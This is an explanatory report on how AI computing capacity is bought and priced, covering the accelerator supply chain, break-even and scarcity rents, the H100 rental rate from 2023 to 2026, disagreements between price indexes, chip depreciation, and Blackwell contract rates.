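# What sets the price of AI computing capacity: shortages, capital and slow supply chains

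## How AI computing capacity is bought, and what sets its price

AI computing capacity is the use of accelerators, the chips that carry out the parallel arithmetic behind AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, whose successive models include the H100, H200, B200 and B300. The standard unit is the GPU-hour, the use of one accelerator for one hour. A company that needs many GPU-hours can buy the machines or rent them from a cloud company. Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out accelerators, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN.

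The hourly price of an accelerator can change a lot within a few months, mostly because AI use can grow in weeks, while the supply of machines takes longer to expand. A new chip factory takes years to build, and a new power connection often does too. Nearly everything in the supply chain between them needs borrowed money.

### From wafer to rented hour

The supply chain begins with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Its most important customer for AI is TSMC of Taiwan, which uses the machines to produce logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do an accelerator's arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die and feed it data. The accelerator cannot work without this memory.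 TSMC then joins the dies and memory into a single module, a step called advanced packaging.

Nvidia designs the module and pays for its production. The research group Epoch AI, in *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, breaks the cost of one module down into $2,900 for memory, $1,100 for packaging, about $1,000 for modules that fail during packaging (a failure ruins the memory and dies already inside), $900 for the logic dies, and a remainder for smaller parts. The logic dies are a small part of the cost, even though making them requires the most sophisticated machines in the supply chain. But a manufacturer can't make the accelerator without them, so in a shortage a part can be worth far more than it cost to make.

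Nvidia's suppliers expand slowly, so it reserves their output long in advance. In the autumn of 2025 its supply commitments were $50.3 billion. In commentary reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, the company said it was ordering to secure components with long lead times (the wait between order and delivery). A year later the commitments had reached $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing. Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter was $107.6 billion, of which $60.1 billion came from hyperscalers and the rest from neoclouds, industrial users and other enterprises.

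Server manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro fit the modules, often eight to a server, into machines with networking equipment and ordinary processors and memory. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of running language models on very cheap old GPUs, cites a British dealer's quote of $600,000 for an eight-GPU B200 system, or $75,000 per accelerator. Epoch AI's figure for the bare module is $6,400. The difference covers the rest of the system and the profit each company makes, of which Nvidia's is the largest.

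A server then needs a building with power. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* describes an arrangement in three layers. Landlords own sites that already have grid connections and substations; many, such as TeraWulf and Core Scientific, used to mine bitcoin there. Neoclouds lease the sites and fill them with servers. The neoclouds' customers sign long contracts that in effect guarantee the landlords' rent. Where the grid cannot deliver enough power in time, developers install their own gas turbines.

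Customers pay the cloud company monthly, and it uses that income to pay its landlord and power supplier. But the server manufacturer and Nvidia expect payment around delivery, years before customers' payments add up to the price of the machine. Lenders cover the gap, so the interest rate affects the price of a GPU-hour.

### Buying, renting and reserving

A buyer with enough capital and a site can order its own servers. It then bears their cost whether or not they are in use, and takes the loss if rental prices fall before it has recovered that cost. Renting shifts some of this risk to the cloud company, and how much depends on the length of the contract.

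The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of capacity each month. *The Great GPU Shortage*, which it published in spring 2026, divides rental into three segments. Short-term rental lasts less than three months and includes on-demand use, where the seller posts an hourly price and the customer can leave at will. Much of this capacity is left over from longer contracts. Mid-term contracts run from three months to about three years, at privately negotiated prices. SemiAnalysis watches the one-year contract most closely, because it is used both by customers outside the AI laboratories and by large buyers who need more capacity than they already have. Long-term agreements last four or five years, and AI laboratories use them to rent blocks of 50 or 100 megawatts, equivalent to roughly 24,000 or 48,000 accelerators of a recent type. The term rate is the hourly price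 that a contract fixes for its whole period.

Most sellers offer capacity in several ways. *Agora* (McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam, 2025) surveyed ten cloud companies and found that all ten sold capacity on demand, nine sold reserved or committed capacity, and five sold "spot" capacity.

"Spot" has two meanings. In commodity markets, and in most writing about GPU rents, the spot price is the price of capacity available now without a long commitment. Cloud companies use the word more narrowly, in "spot instance", to mean spare capacity that is sold at a lower price and available only intermittently. *Deadline-Aware Online Scheduling for LLM Fine-Tuning with Spot Market Predictions* (2025) tracked prices for Nvidia's older A100 chip for ten days on Vast.ai, a marketplace that pools many owners' GPUs. The median price was only about 60% of the 90th-percentile price, so even one model of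 chip on one website rents at a range of hourly prices.

Posted prices also cover only a minority of rentals. SemiAnalysis reports that most are under contracts of six months or more, whose terms rarely become public. Posted prices can differ widely from what customers actually pay. In mid-October 2026, one index of actual H100 transactions was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

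### Why the price moves so far

Providers cannot store unused GPU-hours and sell them later. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) describes capacity for running models as perishable and slow to reconfigure, and notes that some demand can be delayed until a deadline. New machines arrive on schedules set many months earlier, so the number of hours on offer is close to fixed for at least a few months, and when demand rises, any adjustment has to come from customers who decide to use less.

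How far the price must rise to bring demand back down to the available capacity depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity customers want for each 1% change in price. Suppose the elasticity is −0.5 at every price, so that a 1% higher price cuts the hours wanted by about 0.5%. The quantity wanted is then proportional to one over the square root of the price. If demand rises by 20% at every price and capacity is fixed, the price must rise enough to cut the quantity wanted by a factor of 1.2. Because of the square root, this means multiplying the price by 1.2², or 1.44, which is a 44% increase.

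If capacity grows by 5% in the same period, the price rises by a factor of (1.2 / 1.05)², or about 1.31, which removes nearly a third of the increase that would occur with fixed capacity. If capacity grows by 20% and demand stays the same, the price falls by about 31%.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity. The 20% rise in demand raises the price by 20% if the elasticity is −1, but more than doubles it if the elasticity is −0.25. The available measurements are for the output of AI models, not for accelerator-hours. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many companies' models, and estimated preliminary short-run elasticities just above one in size. Lisk (2026) also used OpenRouter data and found an average of about −0.78 or −1.10, depending on how large he assumed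 the whole market to be. His figures include customers who switched to a different group of models and so still need accelerators.

Demand for the hours themselves probably responds less than this, because the rent of accelerators is only part of the price of a model's output. If rent is half the price, a 10% increase in rent raises the price of the output by 5%, and with an elasticity of −1 people use about 5% less of it. That would give an elasticity of about −0.5 for GPU-hours. The one-half is an assumption, so −0.5 only illustrates the approximate size. SemiAnalysis, for a different reason, also calls demand "relatively inelastic (for now)". It argues that AI tools return perhaps five to ten times what they cost, so rents can rise a lot before users give them up.

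Customers also differ in how they respond to price. McDougall and colleagues argue that the leading AI laboratories negotiate their capacity deal by deal and do not expand because of a small price cut, whereas developers running experiments or irregular workloads care about price and change supplier easily. In a shortage, mostly these developers go without. *AI for AI* (2026) models a comparable case for electricity. When supply is fixed and data-centre demand grows fast enough, the more price-sensitive traditional users are eventually pushed out of the market. In the model, this never happens if supply grows quickly enough.

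### Break-even rent and scarcity rent

Whether a given price is high depends on what it costs to provide the hour. The break-even rent is the hourly rate that just repays an accelerator's purchase, financing and running costs over its life:

break-even rent = (K × A + O) / (8,760 × u)

K is the capital cost per accelerator, including its share of the server and network. O is the yearly running cost. There are 8,760 hours in a year, and u is the share of them that the owner manages to rent out. A turns the purchase price into a level yearly payment that covers both repayment and interest:

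A = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

where r is the interest rate and T the life of the accelerator in years. Energy economists have long used the same method for power stations. The formula in NLR's *Equations and Variables in the ATB*, a reference page of an American national laboratory, has the same structure, with a plant's output in place of rented hours and additional terms for fuel and tax.

With illustrative figures of K = $60,000, O = $5,000, u = 0.85, T = 5 and r = 7%, A comes to about 0.244. The owner must therefore recover $14,633 a year for the purchase and $5,000 for running costs, and has 7,446 paid hours in which to do it. The answer is about $2.64 an hour. Changing one input at a time gives an idea of which assumptions matter:

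| Case | Break-even rent per hour |
|---|---|
| Illustrative case | $2.64 |
| Capital cost of $75,000 | $3.13 |
| 70% of hours rented | $3.20 |
| Life of three years | $3.74 |
| Life of six years | $2.36 |
| No interest | $2.28 |

Some published estimates of a machine's hourly cost leave out interest. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) divides the purchase price by the hours in the machine's life and adds power and maintenance, which understates what an owner with debt must charge to break even. Interest rates above 7%, which are common among companies that borrow against their chips, raise the break-even rent further.

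Feng and Stiller (2026) make a similar estimate from different inputs in *Who Pays for Thinking?* They start with an eight-GPU server at $285,000, add 18% for networking and storage, and spread the cost over five years at 9.33%. Yearly operations cost 3.5% of the capital, and hosting costs $150 a month per kilowatt. In the terms above, K is about $42,000 and O about $4,000. Assuming the machine is busy 70% of the time, they get $2.40 an hour before electricity, with a range from $1.90 at 90% use to $3.40 at 50%. The inputs are stated assumptions rather than figures from a cloud company's accounts, but the result is close to $2.64, which gives some support that the illustrative case is plausible.

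The least certain input is probably T, the chip's useful life. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) notes that companies write accelerators off over five or six years and that investors publicly dispute this. T also depends on the rental price. An old chip stays in use as long as its rent exceeds its running cost, so a shortage lengthens the life of chips already installed, as SemiAnalysis points out. An owner who calculates break-even during a shortage is therefore likely to assume a long life and get a low break-even price, which may prove wrong.

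Scarcity rent is whatever customers pay above the break-even rent, and it exists because supply cannot yet expand. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports an implied B200 price of $9.52 an hour at the end of November 2026, roughly three times the table's $3.13 break-even rent for a $75,000 accelerator. An owner earns that difference only while the shortage lasts or a contract fixes the rate, which may be less than five years.

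*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that a binding limit on throughput sustains this rent, and that computing equipment need not earn a permanent rent just because its physical supply is fixed. If better software doubles the work each chip can do but users do not want twice as much, the rent can disappear even if no chips are added.

Scarcity rent also moves up the supply chain. K is a price, so it includes the profits of Nvidia, the memory manufacturers and anyone else selling something scarce. When a server manufacturer raises its prices, the break-even rent rises and part of the cloud company's scarcity rent goes to the manufacturer, though the customer may pay the same as before.

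Rents can fall below break-even because the owner has already paid for the machine by the time it is running. McDougall and colleagues observe that serving another customer on idle capacity costs only the power. Even if leaving machines idle avoided all of O in the illustrative case, their owner would still gain by renting them out at any price above about $0.67 an hour, far less than the $2.64 that justified buying them.

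### Queues, chosen customers, deposits and sublets

On-demand sellers hold a posted price constant, sometimes for months, and let the share of machines in use rise and fall, whereas the calculation of a 44% increase assumes that sellers raise the price until demand matches capacity. They raise the price in one jump, and only when the machines are full and look likely to stay full. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reports a typical case, in which Nebius charged between 17% and 21% more for four Nvidia models from 1 October 2026. The shortage exists before such a jump and has effects other than a higher posted price.

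A shortage can make computing capacity harder to get without raising its quoted price, most obviously by lengthening the wait. SemiAnalysis found that in spring 2026 about half the suppliers it asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. A customer who waits four months for an accelerator at last month's price is worse off than one who got it immediately at that price, but price indexes don't record the difference.

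Sellers can also pick their customers. SemiAnalysis describes some neoclouds that no longer rent out single servers, and others that set contract start and end dates to suit their inventory and choose the best mix of clients for each cluster. A large laboratory with a good credit rating and a five-year need may then get machines at a lower rate than a start-up would have paid.

Prepayment is similar to a price increase that doesn't appear in the quoted price. The customer is in effect lending the seller money, often at no interest, which reduces the seller's other borrowing needs by the same amount. In early 2026 customers were agreeing to pay more than 20% in advance on contracts of four years or longer, though deposits of that size had previously been unusual.

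Finally, tenants may resell capacity when others would pay more than the contract rate. SemiAnalysis heard of tenants who divided up their clusters and sublet the parts. Something similar happened with the chips themselves in 2023, when the purchase price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000 and, according to *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), speculators hoarded them. Resale moves capacity to whoever values it most, but the gain goes to the holder of the old contract. Resale can also be a sign of easing supply. In early December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* described start-ups that may have committed to more capacity than they could use. Subletting at a profit indicates a shortage, whereas subletting at a loss usually indicates that there isn't one.

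### Short of equipment, or short of money

Capacity can fail to grow because equipment is unavailable or because nobody will finance it. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call lists power, financing, memory and chip manufacturing together as constraints, although they behave differently.

When equipment is short, an extra billion dollars of lending adds no accelerators this year. It bids up K, and the extra money goes to the suppliers of the scarce part. When capital is short, the servers and the site are available, and the expected rents would repay them at an ordinary interest rate, but the cloud company must pay a much higher rate or cannot borrow at all. The formula includes the higher rate through r but has no term for a lender's refusal. Long lead times and rising equipment prices are signs of an equipment shortage. If servers go unsold while rents still exceed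 break-even, the shortage is probably of capital.

Neoclouds are especially exposed to the second problem. SemiAnalysis argued in an earlier piece that capital was the only real barrier to entering the business, since Nvidia's margins make the chips by far the largest cost. A five-year contract appeals to neoclouds largely because they can borrow against it for the same five years. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract and passes the capacity on to an AI laboratory, in which case the lender is relying on the hyperscaler's credit rating, which is among the strongest there is.

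A shortage of parts can also lead to a shortage of investment. In January 2026 the price of ordinary server memory rose sharply, and contract prices for the common DDR5 type were on course to reach about five times their level a year earlier. Server manufacturers raised prices by more than the added cost of the parts. Some cloud companies then postponed or abandoned projects that would no longer earn a decent return, which SemiAnalysis counts among the reasons that H100 rents rose that winter. Anyone willing to accept a lower return could still have built some of the capacity these projects would have added.

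Scarce capital can lower rents as well as raise them. Cloud companies that cannot borrow install fewer machines, which keeps rents high a year or so later. But many of their customers also depend on investors' money, and when it runs short they can stop renting much sooner. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden excess of supply. A shortage of equipment alone cannot explain unsold servers, but tighter lending or weaker customer demand might.

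## The H100 rental rate from 2023 to 2026

Nvidia launched the H100 in September 2022. After a shortage, its rent fell for about two years before a second shortage began. The page for Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* listed the rent at $3.10 an hour on 21 November 2026. Later that month, the company's H100 index was $3.08, up 57% from a year earlier. Machines usually get cheaper to rent as they age and better ones arrive, so the H100's rise has become evidence in a dispute about how long AI chips keep their value. It is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the companies that publish rental indexes measure different things.

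SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history that goes back to 2023. The composite index in the table below combines posted prices with surveys of contract prices. The other two columns show the range of the middle half of prices. The contract rates are based on the customer paying 25% in advance.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
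| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| July 2025 | $2.79 | $2.25–3.00 | $1.70–2.00 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
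| April 2026 | – | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

### Two years of falling rents

In the second half of 2023 the composite was more than twice the contract rate. Hyperscalers' high posted prices probably explain part of the gap, since the composite gives them extra weight. The rest may be a premium for renting without a contract, at a time when buyers were also bidding up chip prices. By October 2025 the composite had fallen by 57%, and the middle of the contract range had fallen by 43%, from about $2.98 to $1.70.

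Some people were already calling this a glut in 2024. Cheah's essay *$2 H100s*, published that autumn, described a fall from $8 an hour to $2. He had co-founded Featherless.AI, a company that runs open models for its customers, so he knew the market as a buyer. The table also shows prices falling, but most on-demand H100s still cost between $2.85 and $3.15 an hour in the last quarter of 2024, and $2 was about the middle of the contract range. SemiAnalysis' *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, published around the same time, also describes meaningful declines in on-demand prices within a month.

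Cheah blamed customers who were reselling reserved capacity they didn't need, and he thought that fewer new companies were training large models of their own. TrendForce, relaying a 2025 *Financial Times* report, instead attributed falling GPU rents to small new providers, while Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had left their rates largely unchanged. Prices alone can't distinguish these explanations, because resold hours compete with other hours in the same way as hours on new machines. But resale at a loss means that tenants overestimated their needs, whereas new providers can push rents down even when demand is growing.

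Newer chips are a less convincing cause of most of the decline. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, was only beginning to reach customers in autumn 2024, and about three quarters of the decline in contract rates had happened by the end of that year. Direct competition from Blackwell can therefore explain only the later, smaller part. Blackwell may also have lowered rates before it arrived, if customers refused long H100 contracts because they expected it.

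The composite also dropped by 16% between the second quarter of 2025 and July, while the on-demand range barely moved. Amazon reportedly cut its GPU prices that June, and a cut by one hyperscaler could cause such a drop in an index that gives hyperscalers more weight. The cut is hard to reconcile with the *Financial Times* account of unchanged hyperscaler rates, unless the newspaper meant other chips or treated the cut as an exception.

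### The recovery

Contract rates reached their low in October 2025. By February 2026 on-demand H100s had sold out, and by March the middle of the contract range had risen 38%, to $2.35. The composite hardly moved over the same five months. Sellers with no free machines often leave their posted prices unchanged, so an index that includes those prices can stay flat while a shortage develops.

Other series show a less even rise. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide to Silicon Data's indexes, reports that H100 rents rose by 10% between December 2025 and January 2026, while rents for the older A100 and the newer B200 stayed flat. In March, B200 rents rose by 24% and H100 rents barely changed. Carmen Li, Silicon Data's chief executive, said in theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that rents for all chips had fallen in 2025, and that on-demand rents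 at neoclouds had since risen by 15% to 20% for the A100, H100 and B200.

The H100 rate next rose sharply in late summer, from $2.69 in early August to $3.28 on 7 September, according to Ornn, which runs a trading platform for computing capacity. That day Ornn put the H200 at $4.56 and the B200 at $6.75. 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, for the Korean news site iNews24, that companies unable to get enough of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or its next-generation Rubin chips, were turning to the H100 instead.

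This explanation fits September better than the previous winter. If customers had been settling for H100s because they couldn't get B200s, B200 rents should have been rising too, but they were flat in January. By September the B200 cost about twice as much as the H100, so the H100 was cheaper for any job it could do at more than half the B200's speed, even for customers who could get either.

Growing use of AI models is the other main explanation. According to a summary by Longport, a financial news site, SemiAnalysis emphasises demand from AI agents and from image and video generation in its account of the early 2026 shortage. Agents work through tasks in many steps and run many copies at once. SemiAnalysis also cites the rise in memory prices that led some cloud companies to postpone new capacity.

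Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* links the H100 rental rate to open models, which anyone can download and run on rented machines. Galaxy, a financial company that has invested in Ornn, reports that Ornn's H100 index jumped after recent open-model releases. It also reports that the model marketplace OpenRouter was handling 125 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) per week as in January 2025, and that open models' share had grown from 27% to 75%. OpenRouter became more popular over that period, so the 125-fold increase must overstate the growth in AI use overall.

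Tunguz, a venture investor, makes a similar case for the B200. He found that every major model release since September 2025 came before or during a jump in the chip's rental rate, though he acknowledges that the correlation is imperfect and that supply shocks also matter. But companies now release models so often that most jumps will happen near a release anyway. A stronger test would compare the weeks after a release with other weeks.

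The price of model output is also an imperfect guide to demand for accelerators. In the week to 21 November, Silicon Data's token index, which tracks what users pay for a million tokens, fell from $0.79 to $0.65. The index falls when users move to cheaper models, even if no provider changes its prices. Users who switch to a cheap open model and then use it much more would lower the index while increasing demand for H100s.

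Tenants also worsened the shortage in the short-term market by renewing contracts on clusters that would otherwise have returned to it. GMT8 Press, in another summary of SemiAnalysis' findings, reports that many H100 customers renewed at the original price two or three years after signing. Since contract rates had fallen by more than 40% in the meantime, these customers must have expected to find nothing cheaper.

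One seller, Nebius, raised its posted H100 price from $2.95 an hour in May 2026 to $4.50 from 1 October, Scott reports, and its B300 price from $6.10 to $9.50. The October increase of 17% to 21% accounts for less than half of the H100's rise, so earlier increases since May must have added 26% to 30%. Amazon also reportedly raised its price for reserved blocks of accelerators in January 2026.

Nebius' on-demand rates apply to only a small part of its business, and its $4.50 rate was well above what most H100 renters were paying. The 53% cumulative rise therefore doesn't show how much Nebius' revenue or market rents increased. The October increase does indicate that Nebius expected to keep its machines full at the higher price. The Information reported that some sellers of capacity were cutting their rates by November, although EconoTimes reported that H100 and H200 rents were still rising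 in the week to 28 November.

### How an index arrives at one price

The price of renting an H100 varies widely by seller. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found offers from $1.38 an hour on marketplaces and small clouds to more than $12 at hyperscalers, with Google's list price at about $11.06. An index provider therefore has to decide which prices to include and how much weight to give each one.

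The most basic choice is between completed rentals and advertised prices. Ornn and the exchange company Intercontinental Exchange describe Ornn's index as the first to use only completed transactions (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). Completed rentals show what somebody really paid, but few take place in a shortage, so a small number of urgent or unusually cheap deals can move the index a long way. Advertised prices are more plentiful, but a seller can advertise a rate that nobody pays, or leave a rate unchanged when it has nothing to rent out. SemiAnalysis' surveys include private deals that no website shows, but the answers depend on who responds and how candid they are.

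Including hyperscalers can raise an index substantially. Silicon Data calculates separate indexes for hyperscalers and neoclouds, and in mid-2026 its unofficial guide put the H100 at about $7.40 in the first and $2.60 in the second. An index that combined the two and gave hyperscalers a weight of 20% would show $3.56, or 37% more than the neocloud price, even if no customer paid close to that. Hyperscalers' list prices are also a poor measure of their actual revenue, because large customers negotiate discounts.

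*CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a July draft from the London index company CF Benchmarks, sets out a full method for tracking advertised prices. Every hour, the company would collect on-demand H100 quotes from 15 neoclouds and marketplaces, excluding hyperscalers, then remove duplicates and errors and average the rest. Each quote would count equally, so providers with more listings would carry more weight, regardless of how many hours they rent out. Each provider's share of the total weight would be capped at 25%.

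This cap can change the index. If one marketplace supplies 40 of 100 quotes at $2.50 and several smaller providers supply the other 60 at $3.50, a plain average gives $3.10. Capping the marketplace's weight at 25% raises the index to $3.25. Both figures are reasonable, and they differ only because of the cap.

Index providers also have to filter out mistakes without discarding real price changes. CF Benchmarks' draft excludes a provider if its average price moves by more than 33% from its last accepted figure. Nebius, which is on the list of 15, would have passed this test in October. If it had gone from its May price to its October price in one step, the rule would have excluded it until its price came within 30% of the median provider's. SemiAnalysis also rejects implausible jumps, and it phases in each new survey result, so its composite may be late to show a turn in contract rates.

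### Different readings for the same chip

The mid-October gap between H100 transactions at $2.74 and advertised rates at $3.53 comes from several of these choices. According to EconoTimes, the transaction index covers only neoclouds and gives more weight to high-volume rentals. Large customers tend to get lower rates, which pulls the figure down. The advertised median came from 36 listings by 34 providers, so a company with a few dozen machines counted about as much as one with thousands. It was also preliminary, because the week had not ended. The 79-cent difference therefore doesn't measure the discount a customer can negotiate.

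Even two indexes of completed rentals may disagree. The transaction index rose 4.6% in the 30 days to 16 October, so it was at about $2.62 in mid-September. Ornn's H100 index was at $3.28 on 7 September. Either these are the same index and most of the late-summer rise disappeared in little more than a week, or they are different indexes and two measures of actual transactions were about 20% apart at nearly the same time. In both cases, the 22% rise in Ornn's index up to 7 September is poor evidence of a lasting change in H100 rents.

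Something similar had happened in May, when Ornn's H100 index spiked to about $3.20 and then fell back to $2.63. Silicon Data's index rose slowly to $2.64 over the same period, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*. The guide concludes that the more volatile index probably covers a narrower part of the market. That is plausible, but a smooth index isn't necessarily more accurate, because it will barely move during a real spike if most of its inputs are listings that sellers seldom change.

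Price estimates have differed more for the B200. In early March 2026 Ornn put its rental rate at $2.31, and Silicon Data put it at $4.40. Ornn's figure then rose by 114% in six weeks, as Tunguz reports, to about $4.94. Silicon Data's rose by 24% in March. Ornn's starting figure may have been unusually low, perhaps because few B200s had been rented on the venues it covered, so much of its increase may have been a correction.

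By early December the indexes were closer, but the highest B200 reading was still 35% above the lowest. The readings from Ornn, Silicon Data, SemiAnalysis and Platts, a price-reporting agency best known for oil, ranged from $6.62 to $8.92 an hour. All four were at least twice the illustrative break-even rent of $3.13 for a $75,000 accelerator. On all four indexes, then, B200 owners were collecting a scarcity rent, which ranged from $3.49 an hour on the lowest reading to $5.79 on the highest.

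Comparisons over time need a single index. Silicon Data's 57% rise implies that its H100 figure was about $1.96 in late November 2025, while SemiAnalysis' composite was $2.80 that month. Comparing SemiAnalysis' 2025 price with Silicon Data's 2026 price would give a rise of about 10%, but that figure would mostly reflect the difference between the two methods. Even a correct comparison doesn't show what the average customer pays, because most customers still pay older contract rates.

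These differences matter more now that exchanges want to settle financial contracts against the indexes. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) announced H100 and B200 futures on Silicon Data's indexes from October 2026, subject to regulatory review. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, about one accelerator running for a month, so a one-cent change in the index changes its value by $7.30. Intercontinental Exchange plans similar contracts on Ornn's index. A neocloud that fears lower rents could sell these futures and make money on them if the index falls.

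The protection works only if the neocloud's own rents move with the index. An owner whose rents followed Ornn's index down from $3.20 to $2.63 an hour in May would lose about $416 per accelerator over 730 hours. A contract on Silicon Data's index would have paid it nothing, because that index was rising slightly. The American derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), has raised a similar problem. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) describes a fragmented market in which prices form mainly in opaque private deals and vary dramatically between providers, regions and types of contract. The regulator's preliminary view is that computing capacity may not yet be standardised or liquid enough to resemble the commodities that usually underlie futures. It also worries that dominant companies could influence the price.

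### Whether high rents show that chips last

When a company buys a server, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it. A $60,000 machine reduces annual profit by $10,000 if the company assumes it will last six years, and by $20,000 if it assumes three. In 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who bets on falling share prices, accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by overstating how long their AI chips would last.

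The obvious reply was that H100 rents were rising. Ornn argued that a normal depreciation model would have the chip losing value while customers were paying more for it, 정 reports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that the company's hardware was a durable, productive asset in high demand from renters. Both have a commercial interest in the answer, but their argument can be tested against six-year straight-line depreciation, which lowers the chip's value by a sixth of its original price each year. By some measures, the H100's rent in 2026 was above the level that this schedule would predict.

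Suppose the rent falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the end of the chip's life, T. After t years the remaining share of the original rent is 1 − t/T. Rearranged, this gives T = t / (1 − share). In October 2025 the middle of SemiAnalysis' contract range was 57% of its level in the second half of 2023, about two years before. The implied life is then 4.8 years. The same calculation for March 2026, and for the composite index, gives very different answers:

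| Implied life of an H100 | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From contract rates | 4.8 years | 11.7 years |
| From the composite index | 3.6 years | 4.3 years |

The H100's calculated useful life rose by seven years in five months because a capacity shortage raised contract rates, and the calculation treats the whole rise as if it came from durability. The result also depends heavily on the starting price. The composite began at a very high level in 2023, so it still implies a life well below six years during the shortage. Burry's critics can cite the contract rate of March 2026, and his supporters can cite either the composite or the contract rate of October 2025.

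A more useful test is whether the chip's future rent will cover its remaining book value. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* of a hardware price index gives a median asking price of $40,555 per accelerator for a new eight-GPU H100 server. If an owner paid about that much in 2023 and assumed a six-year life, the chip's book value after three years would be about $20,280. With the illustrative figures used for break-even rent ($5,000 a year in running costs, 85% of hours rented and 7% interest), the H100 would have to earn about $1.71 an hour over the next three years to repay that amount.

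In October 2025 the middle contract rate was $1.70 an hour and had been falling for two years, so Burry's concern was reasonable at the time. The H100 was still far from the end of its working life, because an owner would keep running it at any rent above roughly $0.67 an hour, the running cost in the same example. But a chip can stay in use for six years and lose most of its value in the first three. Spreading its cost evenly over the six years then makes the early profits look too high.

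The shortage helped many owners. If a three-year-old H100 earns $3.10 an hour for one more year, it needs to earn only about $0.94 an hour in each of the following two years. A temporary shortage can therefore make the assumption of a six-year life turn out well for an existing machine, even if it would have been wrong in ordinary conditions. Owners benefit only if they can charge the new rate, and a cluster rented out in 2025 on a long contract still earns the 2025 price.

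Second-hand prices have the same weakness as rents. Buyers pay for the rent a used server can earn, so a shortage raises both. According to Hashrate Index, refurbished H100 servers were on offer for 76% of the price of new ones, a level that a server depreciated in a straight line over six years would reach after about 17 months. A lesser problem is that these are asking prices for servers that probably vary in age.

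The contract renewals are better evidence. GMT8 Press reports that some of them run until 2028, when an H100 from 2023 will be about five years old. The customer has committed to pay for those later years whatever happens to the spot price, though the owner still depends on the customer staying solvent. But the customers signed during a shortage, so their contracts are weak evidence about machines that come up for renewal when capacity is plentiful.

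The H100's recovery is an even weaker guide to the useful life of chips bought in 2026. Owners who bought in 2023 had already paid for their machines when rents recovered, but a buyer in 2026 pays more for hardware because the conditions that raise rents also raise its price. Hashrate Index puts a new B300 server at $68,035 per accelerator. If rents return to break-even after two years, the owner will still have four years of costs to recover on a six-year schedule.

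## The price of a longer contract for Blackwell chips

An owner who bought accelerators in 2026 could avoid the risk of falling rents by fixing the rate for several years, but usually had to accept a lower hourly rate. Large deals are often compared by revenue per megawatt, because power limits how many chips a site can hold. An IT megawatt is one megawatt delivered to the computing equipment, while a gross megawatt also powers the cooling and the rest of the site.

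*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects rates from companies' filings and presentations. CoreWeave told investors in September 2026 that its recent short contracts were priced at about $40 million per megawatt a year. In its August results, IREN reported more than $20 million per IT megawatt for three-year contracts and said it was discussing rates of about $25 million. The rate for IREN's five-year contract with Microsoft is $9.7 billion divided by five years and 200 megawatts, figures from MarketBeat's (2025) summary of IREN's earnings call. In May, IREN (2026) announced that Nvidia would rent chips in 60 megawatts of data centres for $3.4 billion over five years. Those megawatts appear to be gross, so Cape Fear Advisors multiplies the rate by 1.6, IREN's ratio of gross to IT power.

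| Contract | Date | Customer's commitment | Revenue per megawatt-year | Approximate rate per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's short contracts | Third quarter of 2026 | 3–6 months | About $40m | $9.51 |
| IREN's recent contracts | By August 2026 | 3 years | Over $20m | Over $4.76 |
| IREN with Nvidia | May 2026 | 5 years | $18.2–18.7m | $4.33–4.45 |
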